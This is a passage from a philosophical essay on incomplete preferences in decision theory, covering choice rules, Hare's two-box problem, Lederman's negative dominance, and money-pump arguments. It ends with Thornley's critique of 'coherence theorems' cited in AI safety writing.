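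Separating beliefs from values is difficult even when preferences are complete. An outcome's contribution to expected utility is the probability of the state in which it occurs multiplied by its utility in that state, and choices reveal only the product. Someone reluctant to bet on rain may think rain unlikely, or money may be worth less to her on wet days. The standard theory assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, which is called state-independence. The usual axiom requires that if she prefers one prize to another given an event she considers to have at least some minimum probability, she also prefers it given any other event. For complete preferences, this axiom and the others yield exactly one probability function and one utility function, up to the usual choice of scale.

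With gaps, the axiom does less. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, represent incomplete preferences by sets of probability-utility pairs, but the utilities in their theorem are only "almost" state-independent. Nau retells an example of theirs that explains why. There is a best prize worth 1, a worst prize worth 0 and a middle prize. Two advisers disagree:

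| | Chance of rain | Value of the middle prize |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 10% | 0.1 |
| Second adviser | 30% | 0.4 |

The agent prefers one act to another when both advisers strictly prefer it. She then adds that she prefers the middle prize to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best prize, but prefers a gamble with a 40% chance of the best prize to the middle prize. Both gambles otherwise give the worst prize. The first adviser's view no longer fits her preferences, because that adviser thinks the middle prize and the 10% gamble are equally good. The second adviser's view doesn't fit either, because it ranks the middle prize equal to the 40% gamble.

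Averaging preserved the graduate's strict preferences earlier, but here it makes a prize's utility depend on the state. If we average the two advisers' products of probability and utility, the result fits all the agent's preferences, but the middle prize's utility is 0.325 when it rains and about 0.231 when it doesn't. Every other weighted average also gives the prize different utilities in the two states. The agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms that Seidenfeld and colleagues impose, yet no single probability and state-independent utility function extends them.

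Nau avoids the example by starting from weak preference and using a stronger continuity axiom. If the agent specifies how much better the middle prize is than the 10% chance and how much worse it is than the 40% chance, however small the amounts, a contradiction follows from Nau's axioms. He proves that for any preferences satisfying these axioms, at least one probability-utility pair respects every weak preference.

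A second difficulty is that the usual axioms can be too weak. Nau constructs judgements about an act for which every fitting pair of probability and utility functions gives an expected utility of at least 0.564, while the usual axioms commit the agent only to 0.5. The state-independence axiom can transfer preferences between prizes from one event to another, but an agent with many gaps has few to transfer. Nau therefore proposes a stronger axiom. Applying it once raises the figure to 0.54, and further applications bring it ever closer to 0.564. Seidenfeld suggested instead that an agent should adopt any preference whose opposite would violate the axioms.

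Coherent extendibility requires neither remedy, because an agent who stops at 0.5 has a completion, as Bradley's teacher did when she declined to rank Ann and Carol. As before, the question remains whether the agent must also accept what all her completions share. She is easier to excuse here because it takes a computer to see the implication.

Testing for a completion is also harder when neither the probabilities nor the utilities are known. Each constraint then multiplies an unknown probability by an unknown utility, so the programme is no longer linear. If we know either one, the linear test still works.

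### Desirable gambles

Zaffalon and Miranda's *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (2017) gives a simpler account of consistency, based on which gambles an agent would accept. A gamble assigns a gain or loss in utility to each way things could turn out. An earlier version, *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), explains the theory by analogy with logic.

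| Logic | Gambles |
|---|---|
| Tautologies | Gambles that can win and cannot lose |
| Everything that follows from some premises | The "natural extension": all sums of positive multiples of accepted gambles and of gambles that can win and cannot lose |
| Consistency | "Avoiding partial loss": the natural extension does not contain the gamble that always pays zero |
| A consistent theory that includes all its consequences | A coherent set of gambles |

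Suppose someone accepts a gamble that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it is cloudy. She also accepts one that wins 1 if it is cloudy and loses 1 if it rains or is sunny. Together they pay nothing in rain or cloud and lose 1 in sunshine, which is a partial loss. No combination of the two gambles loses in all three kinds of weather, so she would pass a test for guaranteed losses alone.

The natural extension is the smallest coherent set that could contain her accepted gambles. She has a coherent extension if and only if this set avoids partial loss.

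We can then fill the remaining gaps much as Szpilrajn did. Suppose a coherent set contains neither the gamble f nor its opposite, −f. We add f and everything that follows from it. This could introduce the zero gamble only if g + λf = 0 for some gamble g in the set and some positive number λ. But then −f would be a positive multiple of g, so it would already have been in the set. Zorn's lemma extends this argument to infinitely many gaps. Independence therefore doesn't change the earlier conclusion that if preferences have a coherent extension with gaps, they also have one without gaps.

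Zaffalon and Miranda show that these gambles and incomplete preferences over lotteries are equivalent if there is a worst outcome. To translate a preference for p over q into a gamble, we take the difference p − q and drop the entry for the worst outcome. If private lessons are the second graduate's worst outcome, her three judgements become the gambles (1, 0), (−0.5, 1) and (0.4, −1), where the first number is for the orchestra and the second for law. With weights 0.1, 1 and 1, they add up to (0, 0), so her conflict is a partial loss.

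Complete preferences correspond to coherent sets that contain either f or −f for every gamble f except zero. Some of these sets cannot be represented by any expected-utility function. In an example from the 2015 version, a person accepts every gamble on a coin toss in which the gains exceed the losses, and also accepts bets on tails at equal stakes. Her probability of tails must be one half, since if it were higher she would also accept bets on tails at slightly worse odds. A single probability cannot represent her preferences, because she favors tails only to break ties.

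### Continuity against gaps

Continuity usually attracts less criticism than completeness, and economists often treat it as a technical assumption. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, show that it can rule out gaps. They consider two versions:

- **Open:** if x is strictly better than y, then for any z, x mixed with a small enough chance of z is still better than y.
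- **Closed:** if y mixed with any chance of x, however small, is at least as good as z, then y itself is at least as good as z.

An agent who satisfies both, along with transitivity and independence, and who has at least one strict preference, has no gaps at all.

For example, the first graduate prefers law with the raise (A⁺) to law without it (A), and she has a gap between A and music (B). We can compare A with a lottery that gives B with probability r and A⁺ otherwise.

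1. At r = 0 the lottery is just A⁺, which is better than A. At r = 1 it is B, which she can't compare with A.
2. By the closed axiom, there is a largest r at which the lottery is at least as good as A. It is below 1, because of the gap.
3. At that point the lottery cannot be strictly better than A. If it were, the open axiom would let us add a little more chance of B.
4. So the lottery is exactly as good as A. Replace A⁺ in it with A, which is worse. By independence, A is now better than a lottery between A and B, and so A is better than B.

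That contradicts the gap. In effect, the two axioms require her to find an exact exchange rate between the raise and the difference between the careers.

The standard continuity axiom is slightly weaker than the open one because it applies only when z is worse than y. Even so, together with the closed axiom, it allows a gap between two options only if nothing is better than both and nothing is worse than both. The graduate can surely imagine a career better than both law and music, so the two axioms would rule out her gap.

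Preferences that satisfy the multi-utility theorem satisfy the closed axiom, so if they have gaps and at least one strict preference, they violate the open one. Suppose again that one of the graduate's functions gives no weight to pay. Add to law with the raise a one-in-a-million chance of much duller legal work. That function now ranks the result below law without the raise, so she no longer strictly prefers the option with the raise. This is odd, because a thousand pounds a year would seem worth so small a risk. If both functions gave some weight to pay, she would keep that preference, but she would lose another one in the same way, for some pair on which one function is exactly indifferent. Bewley's rule, on which one act is strictly preferred to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability, can preserve the open axiom and give up the closed one.

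McCarthy and Mikkola think the two axioms are about equally plausible in the abstract, so choosing between them would have to depend on what the preferences represent. They add that someone could treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness or against independence.

Lederman has a separate reason to question independence. Under his principle of Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. Suppose the graduate's two functions give law the values 3 and 0, music 0 and 3, and teaching 1 and 1. She has a gap between teaching and each of the other careers. But a coin toss between law and music is worth 1.5 on both functions, so she prefers it to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. Lederman shows that independence conflicts with Negative Dominance when there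 are gaps and a rich enough range of options, and he develops a theory that gives up independence.

His example is uncomfortable, but I don't think it is decisive. Each of her ways of weighing the careers favours the coin toss, and their different reasons for favouring it don't obviously count against it. The argument from continuity to completeness seems weaker. The open, closed and standard versions of continuity are equivalent when preferences are complete, so much of their appeal may come from thinking about that case. An agent who violates the open axiom need not regard anything as infinitely bad. A tiny added risk can remove her preference simply because one of her utility functions rated the two options equally, so the risk makes that function rank the preferred option lower.

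Coherent extendibility makes it unnecessary to choose between the two continuity axioms. It applies them to a completion of the graduate's preferences, where they are equivalent, rather than to the preferences themselves. It also allows her to have no view on how the coin toss compares with teaching, because either of her functions still provides a completion.

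## How should an agent with gaps choose?

A graduate who cannot rank law and music still has to choose. The usual rule is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other available option. If law and music are her only options, neither meets that standard, so the rule leaves her with nothing to choose. Bradley holds that when two options are incomparable, it should normally be permissible to choose either. Several weaker rules allow this, but they differ in how they treat compromises and gambles.

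### Maximality and Levi's rule

Suppose she could also take a job in arts administration, and her two utility functions value the options as follows.

| Option | Income and security | The work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |
| Arts administration | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under maximality, she may choose an option as long as she doesn't strictly prefer another available option to it. No option is at least as good as another on both functions, so she may choose any of the three. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule, also called E-admissibility, under which she may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of her functions. This rule permits law or music but not arts administration. Averaging her functions doesn't make arts administration the best option either. If income has weight w and the work has weight 1 − w, law is worth w and music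 1 − w, and one of these is always at least 0.5.

A defender of maximality can say that the agent prefers neither law nor music to arts administration, so taking it goes against none of her preferences. A defender of Levi's rule can reply that, however she settles the weights, she will think another job would have been better. But if she can toss a coin between law and music, both rules exclude arts administration. The toss is worth 0.5 on both functions, so she prefers it to arts administration, and maximality rules that job out too.

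Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, for agents with a convex set of probabilities, meaning one that contains every average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the claim that the rules ordinarily agree when the sets of probabilities and utilities are closed and convex. The arts job example shows that these conditions are not quite enough. The menu must also include mixtures of its options, and then the rules agree except over ties.

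A set is closed if it includes its own limits. Schervish and colleagues show that the rules can differ when the set isn't closed, even if the menu includes every mixture. The same can happen with utilities. Suppose the graduate's possible weights on income come arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. For any t up to 1, she can give up t² units of income for t units of enjoyment. At each weight, a small enough trade is an improvement, so her present job is never best. But no single trade is an improvement at every weight, so maximality lets her keep it.

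What Levi's rule permits also depends on whether we include averages of her utility functions. If arts administration were worth 0.6 on both functions, it would beat the coin toss. Neither function would rank it first, but their average would. Including the average changes none of her preferences, so it would be strange if doing so changed what she may choose. I think the rule is more plausible if it counts every coherent completion of her preferences, including averages.

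### Strong Maximality

Bradley thinks maximality is too permissive for agents whose preferences are not transitive. Suppose his teacher has one prize to award. She ranks Ann above Bob, holds Bob and Carol equal, and has a gap between Ann and Carol. By maximality she may choose Ann or Carol but not Bob, although she has judged Carol and Bob to be equally good. Bradley objects that she should treat equals alike, and he proposes a rule called Strong Maximality. She can apply it by elimination:

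1. Strike out every option that is worse than another option on the menu.
2. Strike out every option that she judges exactly as good as one she has already struck out.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to remove, and choose from what is left.

The teacher strikes out Bob and then Carol, which leaves Ann. When preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality gives the same result as maximality.

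Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, Strong Maximality leaves something to choose from every menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. The tea drinker who is indifferent between 5 and 6 grams of sugar and between 6 and 7, but prefers 5 to 7, violates that condition. If she is offered all three cups, Strong Maximality rules out the one with 7 grams, then the one with 6, then the one with 5, so she has nothing left to choose.

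For Suzumura-consistent preferences, Strong Maximality allows exactly the options that come first in some completion of the agent's judgements about the menu. It is therefore close to Levi's rule, but it ignores judgements involving options that are not on the menu. If only Ann and Carol are eligible, the teacher may choose Carol, but once Bob is eligible too, she must choose Ann. Bob's eligibility doesn't affect how good Ann and Carol are, so this change is hard to justify unless seeing his name reminds the teacher of the two judgements that link Ann and Carol.

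### Maxmin expected utility

A more cautious agent can use maxmin expected utility, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest figure is 0 for both law and music and 0.4 for arts administration, so maxmin selects arts administration, the one job that Levi's rule excludes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maxmin arguably much too cautious, because it uses only each option's lowest figure. A job worth 0.39 on one function and 100 on the other would lose to arts administration. A variant gives weight α to the lowest figure and 1 − α to the highest. Law and music are then worth 1 − α each, so arts administration wins only if α is above 0.6.

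Maxmin has a further problem when the functions express different values. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could add 1 to every figure for the work itself without changing the graduate's preferences. The lowest figures would then be 1 for law, 0 for music and 0.4 for arts administration, and maxmin would favour law. The rule makes sense for her only if the two scales are comparable. An agent with one utility function and several probability functions doesn't have this problem, because all her expected utilities are on the same scale.

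### One relation for judgement and another for choice

People with gaps in their preferences still end up choosing, so some economists describe them with two preference relations. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) call a preference objectively rational if the agent can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Objective preferences may have gaps, but subjective ones may not, because she must eventually decide. The economists compare the objective relation to criminal law, where a court can leave a charge unproven, and the subjective relation to civil law, where a court has to find for one of the parties.

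They link the relations with two axioms:

- **Consistency:** if an option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- **Caution:** a sure outcome is subjectively at least as good as an uncertain option, unless the uncertain option is objectively at least as good as the sure outcome.

Together with more standard conditions on each relation, these axioms imply that a single set of probabilities represents both. One option is objectively preferred to another if it is better under every probability in the set, while subjective preferences follow maxmin. Consider again the person who put the chance of sunshine between 20% and 50%, and suppose that getting wet is worth 0 to her and walking dry without an umbrella is worth 1. Carrying the umbrella is then worth one third, since she would be indifferent at a one-in-three chance of sunshine. Leaving it at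 home is worth between 0.2 and 0.5. Because one third falls within that range, she has no objective preference, but by Caution she takes the umbrella.

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental and Caution as only one possibility, and an extreme one. Suppose an option gains 1 in every state of the world but one, where it loses a tiny amount. An agent who follows Caution and has no information about the probabilities would choose a sure outcome of 0 instead. As an alternative, they suggest that the agent pick one probability from the set and maximise expected utility with it.

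That alternative is closer to coherent extendibility, because the maxmin ranking violates independence and so is not a coherent completion of her objective preferences. If she knows nothing about the weather, a bet that pays 1 if it rains and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't both have a lowest expected utility of 0, so she is subjectively indifferent between them. A coin toss between the bets has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the weather, so she prefers the toss to either bet. The maxmin ranking can also lose strict preferences. She objectively prefers the bet on rain to nothing, but maxmin ranks them equal because, for all she knows, rain has probability zero. Her objective preferences still have a coherent completion, but she would have to depart from maxmin to act on one.

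If these axioms hold, an observer who sees only the subjective preferences can recover the objective ones. One option is objectively at least as good as another exactly when it stays subjectively at least as good after we mix both, in any proportion, with any third option. The bets on rain and on dry weather fail this test. They are subjectively equal, but mixing the dry-weather bet equally with the rain bet gives 0.5 for certain, while mixing the rain bet with itself still gives 0 at worst.

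Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, start from comparisons the agent finds easy. These form a transitive relation that may have gaps. A second relation records what she picks from every pair, including the hard ones, so it is complete but may be intransitive. It must keep all the weak and strict preferences of the first relation. If she picks x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, she must also pick x over z. The same holds if the sure comparison comes first. The graduate who keeps whatever job she has fits this model. She is sure only that the raise is an improvement, and her pairwise choices between music and either law job count as ties.

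To choose from a larger menu, the agent first removes every option she is sure is worse than another. She may then choose from the smallest group of remaining options whose members each beat every option outside the group in pairwise choice. Suppose she would take law over music, music over teaching and teaching over law, but is sure only that factory work is worse than teaching. She removes factory work and may take any of the other three, because they form a cycle. Nishimura and Ok can therefore describe people whose choices go in circles, since coherent extendibility only requires settled judgements to be free of cycles.

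### Two opaque boxes

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare raised a harder problem, about gambles between unranked options. In a version with the graduate's careers, a fair coin toss decides which of two closed boxes, left-hand or right-hand, holds a law contract and which holds a music contract. The right-hand box also gets a bonus worth 0.1 on both of her utility functions. She may take one box. In each pair below, the first number is her utility for income and security, and the second is her utility for the work itself.

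| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right box | law and bonus (1.1, 0.1) | music and bonus (0.1, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Left box | music (0, 1) | law (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The right-hand box has the higher expected utility on both functions and on every average of them. But whether the coin landed heads or tails, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Must she take the right-hand box?

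Hare leans towards yes. On his theory, prospectism, she may choose an option if and only if it maximises expected utility on some coherent completion of her preferences. This is Levi's rule applied to completions, and every completion favours the right box. Hare also argues that the bonus gives her a reason to take the right box, and that she knows of no reason to take the left one. Finally, he compares the case with one in which a single box contains one of the two contracts, and she only has to decide whether to take the bonus as well. She obviously should, and the careers and their chances are the same in both cases.

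The opposing argument is that if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, whatever she found. Since she knows this in advance, it seems that she can defer to her better-informed self and take either.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend this view in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They call an action competitive if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Under their criterion, Competitiveness, a competitive action is always permissible if it does not affect how likely the states are. Taking the left box is competitive, so she may take it, and prospectism is false.

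Bales and colleagues reply to Hare's first argument with another example involving two boxes. After a house fire, a charity offers you a voucher for a suit shop or one for a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and the right box also holds a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the suit voucher is on the right and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. You would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than any outcome with the suit voucher, but you otherwise have no preference between the vouchers. Counted item by item, each box offers the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so the dollar is the only difference. But you should take the left box, because only it might contain the combination you most want. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons apply to whole outcomes and not to their parts. This refutes the argument from the bonus, but it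 does not affect the argument from expected utility, because expected utility is calculated from whole outcomes.

Bales and colleagues object to the comparison with a single box because changing the odds affects the two cases differently. Suppose the law contract goes in the right box only if a die lands on six. The right box is then worth about (0.27, 0.93) and the left (0.83, 0.17), so prospectism permits either. With these numbers, it requires her to take the right box only if the chance that it holds the law contract is between 45% and 55%. In the single-box case, she should take the bonus whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising, but it seems reasonable to me. A fair coin gives both boxes the same chance of holding the law contract, while the die gives the left box a much better chance, which she could weigh against the bonus.

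The main difficulty for Competitiveness arises when we add a third box with the same contract as the right box but no bonus. The right box is better than the third box however the coin landed. The third and left boxes both offer an even chance of law or music, and differ only in which side of the coin gives which career. If she thinks these two equally good, transitivity requires her to prefer the right box to the left. A defender of Competitiveness therefore has to say that she may have a gap between two boxes that offer the same careers at the same odds. I find that harder to accept than the claim that she must take the bonus.

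Bales and colleagues also find Strong Competitiveness appealing, though their argument doesn't need it. This stronger principle requires her to choose a competitive action whenever some actions are competitive and others are not. Suppose one option gives her law with the bonus for certain, and the other gives her law without the bonus on heads and music on tails. The certain option is better on heads and no worse on tails, so she would have to take it. But on the function that values the work itself, the certain option is worth 0.1 and the gamble is worth 0.5. Someone torn between law and music could surely want the chance of music.

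Coherent extendibility does not settle whether she may take the left box. Any completion that satisfies independence and keeps her preference for the bonus ranks the right box first, so she cannot coherently prefer the left. But she could still have no preference between the boxes. Maximality applied to her actual preferences would then let her take the left box, while Levi's rule applied to her completions would not.

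### Negative dominance

Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, she may prefer one lottery to another only if some result of the first is better than some result of the second. She can still prefer the right box, because it might contain law with the bonus and the left might contain law without it. The principle rules out preferring a lottery when the alternative is a sure thing that she cannot rank against any of the lottery's results.

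Lederman shows that modest assumptions conflict with independence. A consumer might like apples and oranges but have no view about trading one for the other. If a gamble affects only one fruit, she values the gamble at its average outcome.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing two apples is as good to her as no change, and so is the same gamble on oranges. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four results a one-in-four chance is also as good as no change.
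2. Now add two oranges to the result in which she loses apples, and two apples to the result in which she loses oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
3. Two of the results now include a gain of two oranges, one with no change in apples and the other with a loss of two. By independence, she can replace both with their average, a loss of one apple and a gain of two oranges. The remaining two results average to a gain of two apples and a loss of one orange.
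4. So she prefers a coin toss between these two trades to no change, although she prefers neither trade to no change.

Lederman shows that the conflict also arises if she is averse to risk or values each extra apple less than the last, and if she accepts some trades between the fruits.

One response is to require completeness. An agent without gaps satisfies Negative Dominance on any plausible theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hare and Lederman as trying to reveal what is paradoxical about incomplete preferences. A smaller change is to restrict where gaps can occur. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have studied preferences where, if an agent cannot rank certain options against the status quo, she cannot rank a mixture of them against it either. The consumer could then be unsure about giving up apples for oranges, but not also about comparable trades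 of oranges for apples, since an average of the two could be a clear gain. Lederman replies that if she can be unsure about one, she can surely be unsure about the other.

The consumer could also give up her simple attitude to gambles on one fruit. Lederman proves that independence and Negative Dominance are compatible if her set of utility functions includes every function that never assigns lower utility to more fruit. But she would then have no preference between one apple for certain and a 99% chance of a thousand apples, because some functions in the set assign the same utility to every number of apples above zero.

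Lederman's own solution is to weaken independence. In his theory, the consumer values a lottery at its average only if she can compare all its possible results with one another. She also prefers one lottery to another if the first stochastically dominates the second, which means that we can pair equally likely results of the two so that the first lottery's result is never worse and sometimes better. He proves that these conditions are consistent with Negative Dominance. The drawback is that a coin toss between two gambles need not be as good to her as no change, even if each gamble is. Caring about certainty, which people can cite as their reason for violating independence in Allais's problem, does not explain this violation, and Lederman accepts that it needs a new justification.

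The remaining option is to reject Negative Dominance. Anyone who combines independence with the consumer's simple attitude to single-fruit gambles must do this. Lederman defends the principle by arguing that the consumer will take home only one of the lottery's results, and she prefers none of them to what she has. But the graduate will also take home only the contents of one box, and however the coin landed, she does not prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left. Lederman's theory still requires her to prefer the right box, because it stochastically dominates the left. If the graduate can prefer the right box without preferring its contents in any state, it is unclear why the consumer's lack of preference for any of the results should stop her from preferring her coin toss.

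## Can an agent with gaps be led into a loss by a series of choices?

Suppose the graduate holds the law job at its original salary (A). A stranger offers to swap it for the career in music (B). She knows that if she accepts, he will offer to swap music for the same law job at £1,000 a year less (A⁻). She prefers A to A⁻ and cannot rank music against either. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she ends up in the same job on a lower salary. Chang described a money pump like this in 1997, and this kind of case is the main argument that gaps in preference do harm.

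### Permitted swaps and preferred swaps

In the money pump against cyclic preferences, the agent strictly prefers every swap. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. After three swaps, she is back to the mushroom slice she started with, but a penny poorer. She could have stopped only by turning down something she wanted more.

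The graduate can keep law, or take music and stop there, without going against any preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step, so this pump is not forcing. It would also be a poor way to make money, because the stranger might only end up trading a music career for a law job.

Foresight also helps the graduate, who can plan to make at most one of the swaps. It need not help the pizza eater. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a pump that works on agents with cyclic preferences who look ahead. In a pump of this kind, she has an onion slice and expects three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

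1. Pay a penny and keep the onion slice.
2. Swap it for pineapple.
3. Swap it for mushroom.

At the third offer she would take mushroom, which she prefers to onion. The second offer is therefore a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. The first is then a choice between paying a penny for onion and ending up with pineapple, so she pays the penny. She could have kept the onion slice for nothing by refusing all three offers.

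### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson claims that a longer series of offers can force a loss on an agent with gaps too. Suppose the graduate cannot rank music against the law job even at £2,000 less (A⁻⁻), and cannot rank the law job against music at £1,000 less (B⁻). She holds A and knows that these offers are coming:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | She gets offer 2 |
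| 2 | A⁻⁻ | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | She keeps A |

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires a certain kind of caution. She should not pass up an option to face a later choice that might leave her with something worse and could not leave her with anything better. She reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4 she cannot rank A and B⁻, so she might take either.
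- At offer 3 she can have B. Refusing might leave her with B⁻, which is worse, or with A, which is not better. So she would accept.
- At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. She cannot rank them, so she might take either.
- At offer 1 she can have A⁻. Refusing might leave her with A⁻⁻, which is worse, or with B, which is not better. So she accepts.

She has lost £1,000 a year, and refusing every offer would have cost her nothing. If small changes in money don't close her gaps, Gustafsson can add further rounds before these and make her pay a large sum to avoid them.

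The requirement of caution carries most of the argument. Gustafsson derives it from four claims about the original pump with two swaps:

- Making both swaps is irrational, because she gets A⁻ when she could have kept A.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- The second swap is not irrational. By then she can no longer have A, and she does not prefer music to A⁻. Gustafsson calls the principle behind this decision-tree separability: only the options she can still reach should matter to her.
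- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she will in fact do later.

So the first swap is irrational, even if she would then stay in music. This is surprising, since music is no worse than what she gave up, and it is more surprising if she is certain that she would stay. Gustafsson replies that his premises don't involve her beliefs, so they should be no less plausible when she is certain. He thinks the result seems odd because we imagine that it would be irrational for her to depart from her plan, which contradicts separability.

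Rabinowicz challenges the second claim. He imagines an agent torn between two complete rankings, B above A above A⁻ and A above A⁻ above B. The first swap is an improvement according to one ranking and the second according to the other, so neither swap is irrational on its own, but making both is. Gustafsson answers that this example leaves out foresight, and that a rule against the whole sequence could not guide her at any moment if it never ruled out a particular choice. But a plan can guide her. If she decides at the start to stay in music, she knows what to do when the second offer comes.

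Gustafsson requires only that an agent could rank any two options if she compared them, as in the reply from compact rules. So even if he is right, she need not rank every pair in advance.

### Keeping what one has

Mandler's agent, who declines to swap between options she cannot rank, avoids both pumps. She refuses the music career when she holds A, and she refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers. She never suffers the kind of harm Mandler had in mind, which is ending up with less than she started with.

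She can still miss a gain. Suppose the stranger offers to swap law (A) for music (B), and then music for law with a raise (A⁺). She refuses the first swap and keeps A. Foresight does not help, because she knows she would also keep music once she had it. Her plan is dominated, meaning that another available plan, accepting both swaps, leads to something she prefers. By the strict definition this is not a money pump, since she never had A⁺ to keep, but it is hard to see why someone should care about losing £1,000 and not about failing to gain it.

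### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different policy, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the graduate gives up A for music, she will then refuse A⁻. She can still swap freely between options she cannot rank.

Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose she turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and would not have turned A down.

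The policy also undermines the reasoning in Gustafsson's longer pump. Having refused B, she would not accept B⁻ at offer 4, and having refused A⁻, she would not accept A⁻⁻ at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to A or B, so caution no longer favours A⁻. But the policy depends only on what she has already turned down, which at offer 1 is nothing, so it does not forbid her to take A⁻. Thornley later proposed a broader rule called Caprice, under which she also considers better options that she can reach by a series of swaps. This rule also leads her to swap A for B when she knows that she can then swap B for A⁺.

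Gustafsson would object that A is a sunk cost once the graduate has given it up. Thornley can reply that her memory of A only affects her choice between options when she prefers neither. She never has to take an option she likes less than another available one, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences may have to in order to stick to a plan. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking whether capable agents with gaps will suffer losses. An agent who reliably follows the policy avoids the loss, whether or not abandoning the policy would be irrational.

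John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objects that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery. Suppose that if the graduate gives up A for B, there is an even chance that she will later be offered A⁺, which she would accept. She is then choosing between A and a lottery with equal chances of A⁺ and B. If she cannot rank these, he says, keeping A is not a mistake.

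A critic could say that it is, because swapping turns out better if the offer comes and no worse if it does not. This is the thought behind Strong Competitiveness, and Thornley shows that it leads to circular preferences. Let B⁺ be music with a raise, and suppose that a coin toss determines the result of each option:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B⁻ | A⁺ |
| 3 | A | A |
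| 4 | A⁻ | B⁺ |

If she has a gap between every law job and every music job in this example, each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way and unranked against it if the coin lands the other way. Option 4 compares with option 1 in the same way. The critic's reasoning would therefore require her to prefer each option to the next and the last to the first, which is a cycle, so the reasoning cannot be right in general.

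### What the coherence theorems prove

Thornley's policy is part of his broader argument that no theorem shows that an agent will be liable to follow dominated plans unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" show this, and they infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley goes through the results that people cite as coherence theorems.

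| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents who satisfy certain axioms are representable as expected-utility maximisers | They do not mention dominated plans |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
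| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

He accepts that money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses. But they are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions that one can deny, including that agents will not follow a policy like his. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to agents with gaps if the argument for completeness fails.

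*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is one of the works that make the claim he attacks. In one of its examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, when she could have kept all her fruit. The essay concludes that if no consistent exchange rate explains an agent's trades, the agent could have ended up with more. The argument is good, but it supports only the claim that some exchange rate must fit the trades the agent makes. An agent who has no view on most trades and declines them can easily meet this requirement. It resembles coherent extendibility more than completeness.

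Some of Thornley's critics suggest that a weaker theorem could replace the missing one. An agent with transitive preferences who avoids dominated plans might act as if she had picked a utility function at random beforehand and then followed it. Anyone watching a single series of choices could then describe her as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley replies that her behaviour across different situations can still reveal gaps in her preferences, much as the graduate's choices from different menus did.

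Another objection is that he has replaced one assumption with several, since his agent needs foresight and a particular policy. He grants that these are assumptions, but says if an agent loses because it cannot see what is coming, we should blame its foresight, not its preferences.

### Petersen's rule for plans

Sami Petersen has developed a formal version of this defence. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Bradley's elimination procedure to whole plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

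1. It survives Strong Maximality among the plans still open to the agent.
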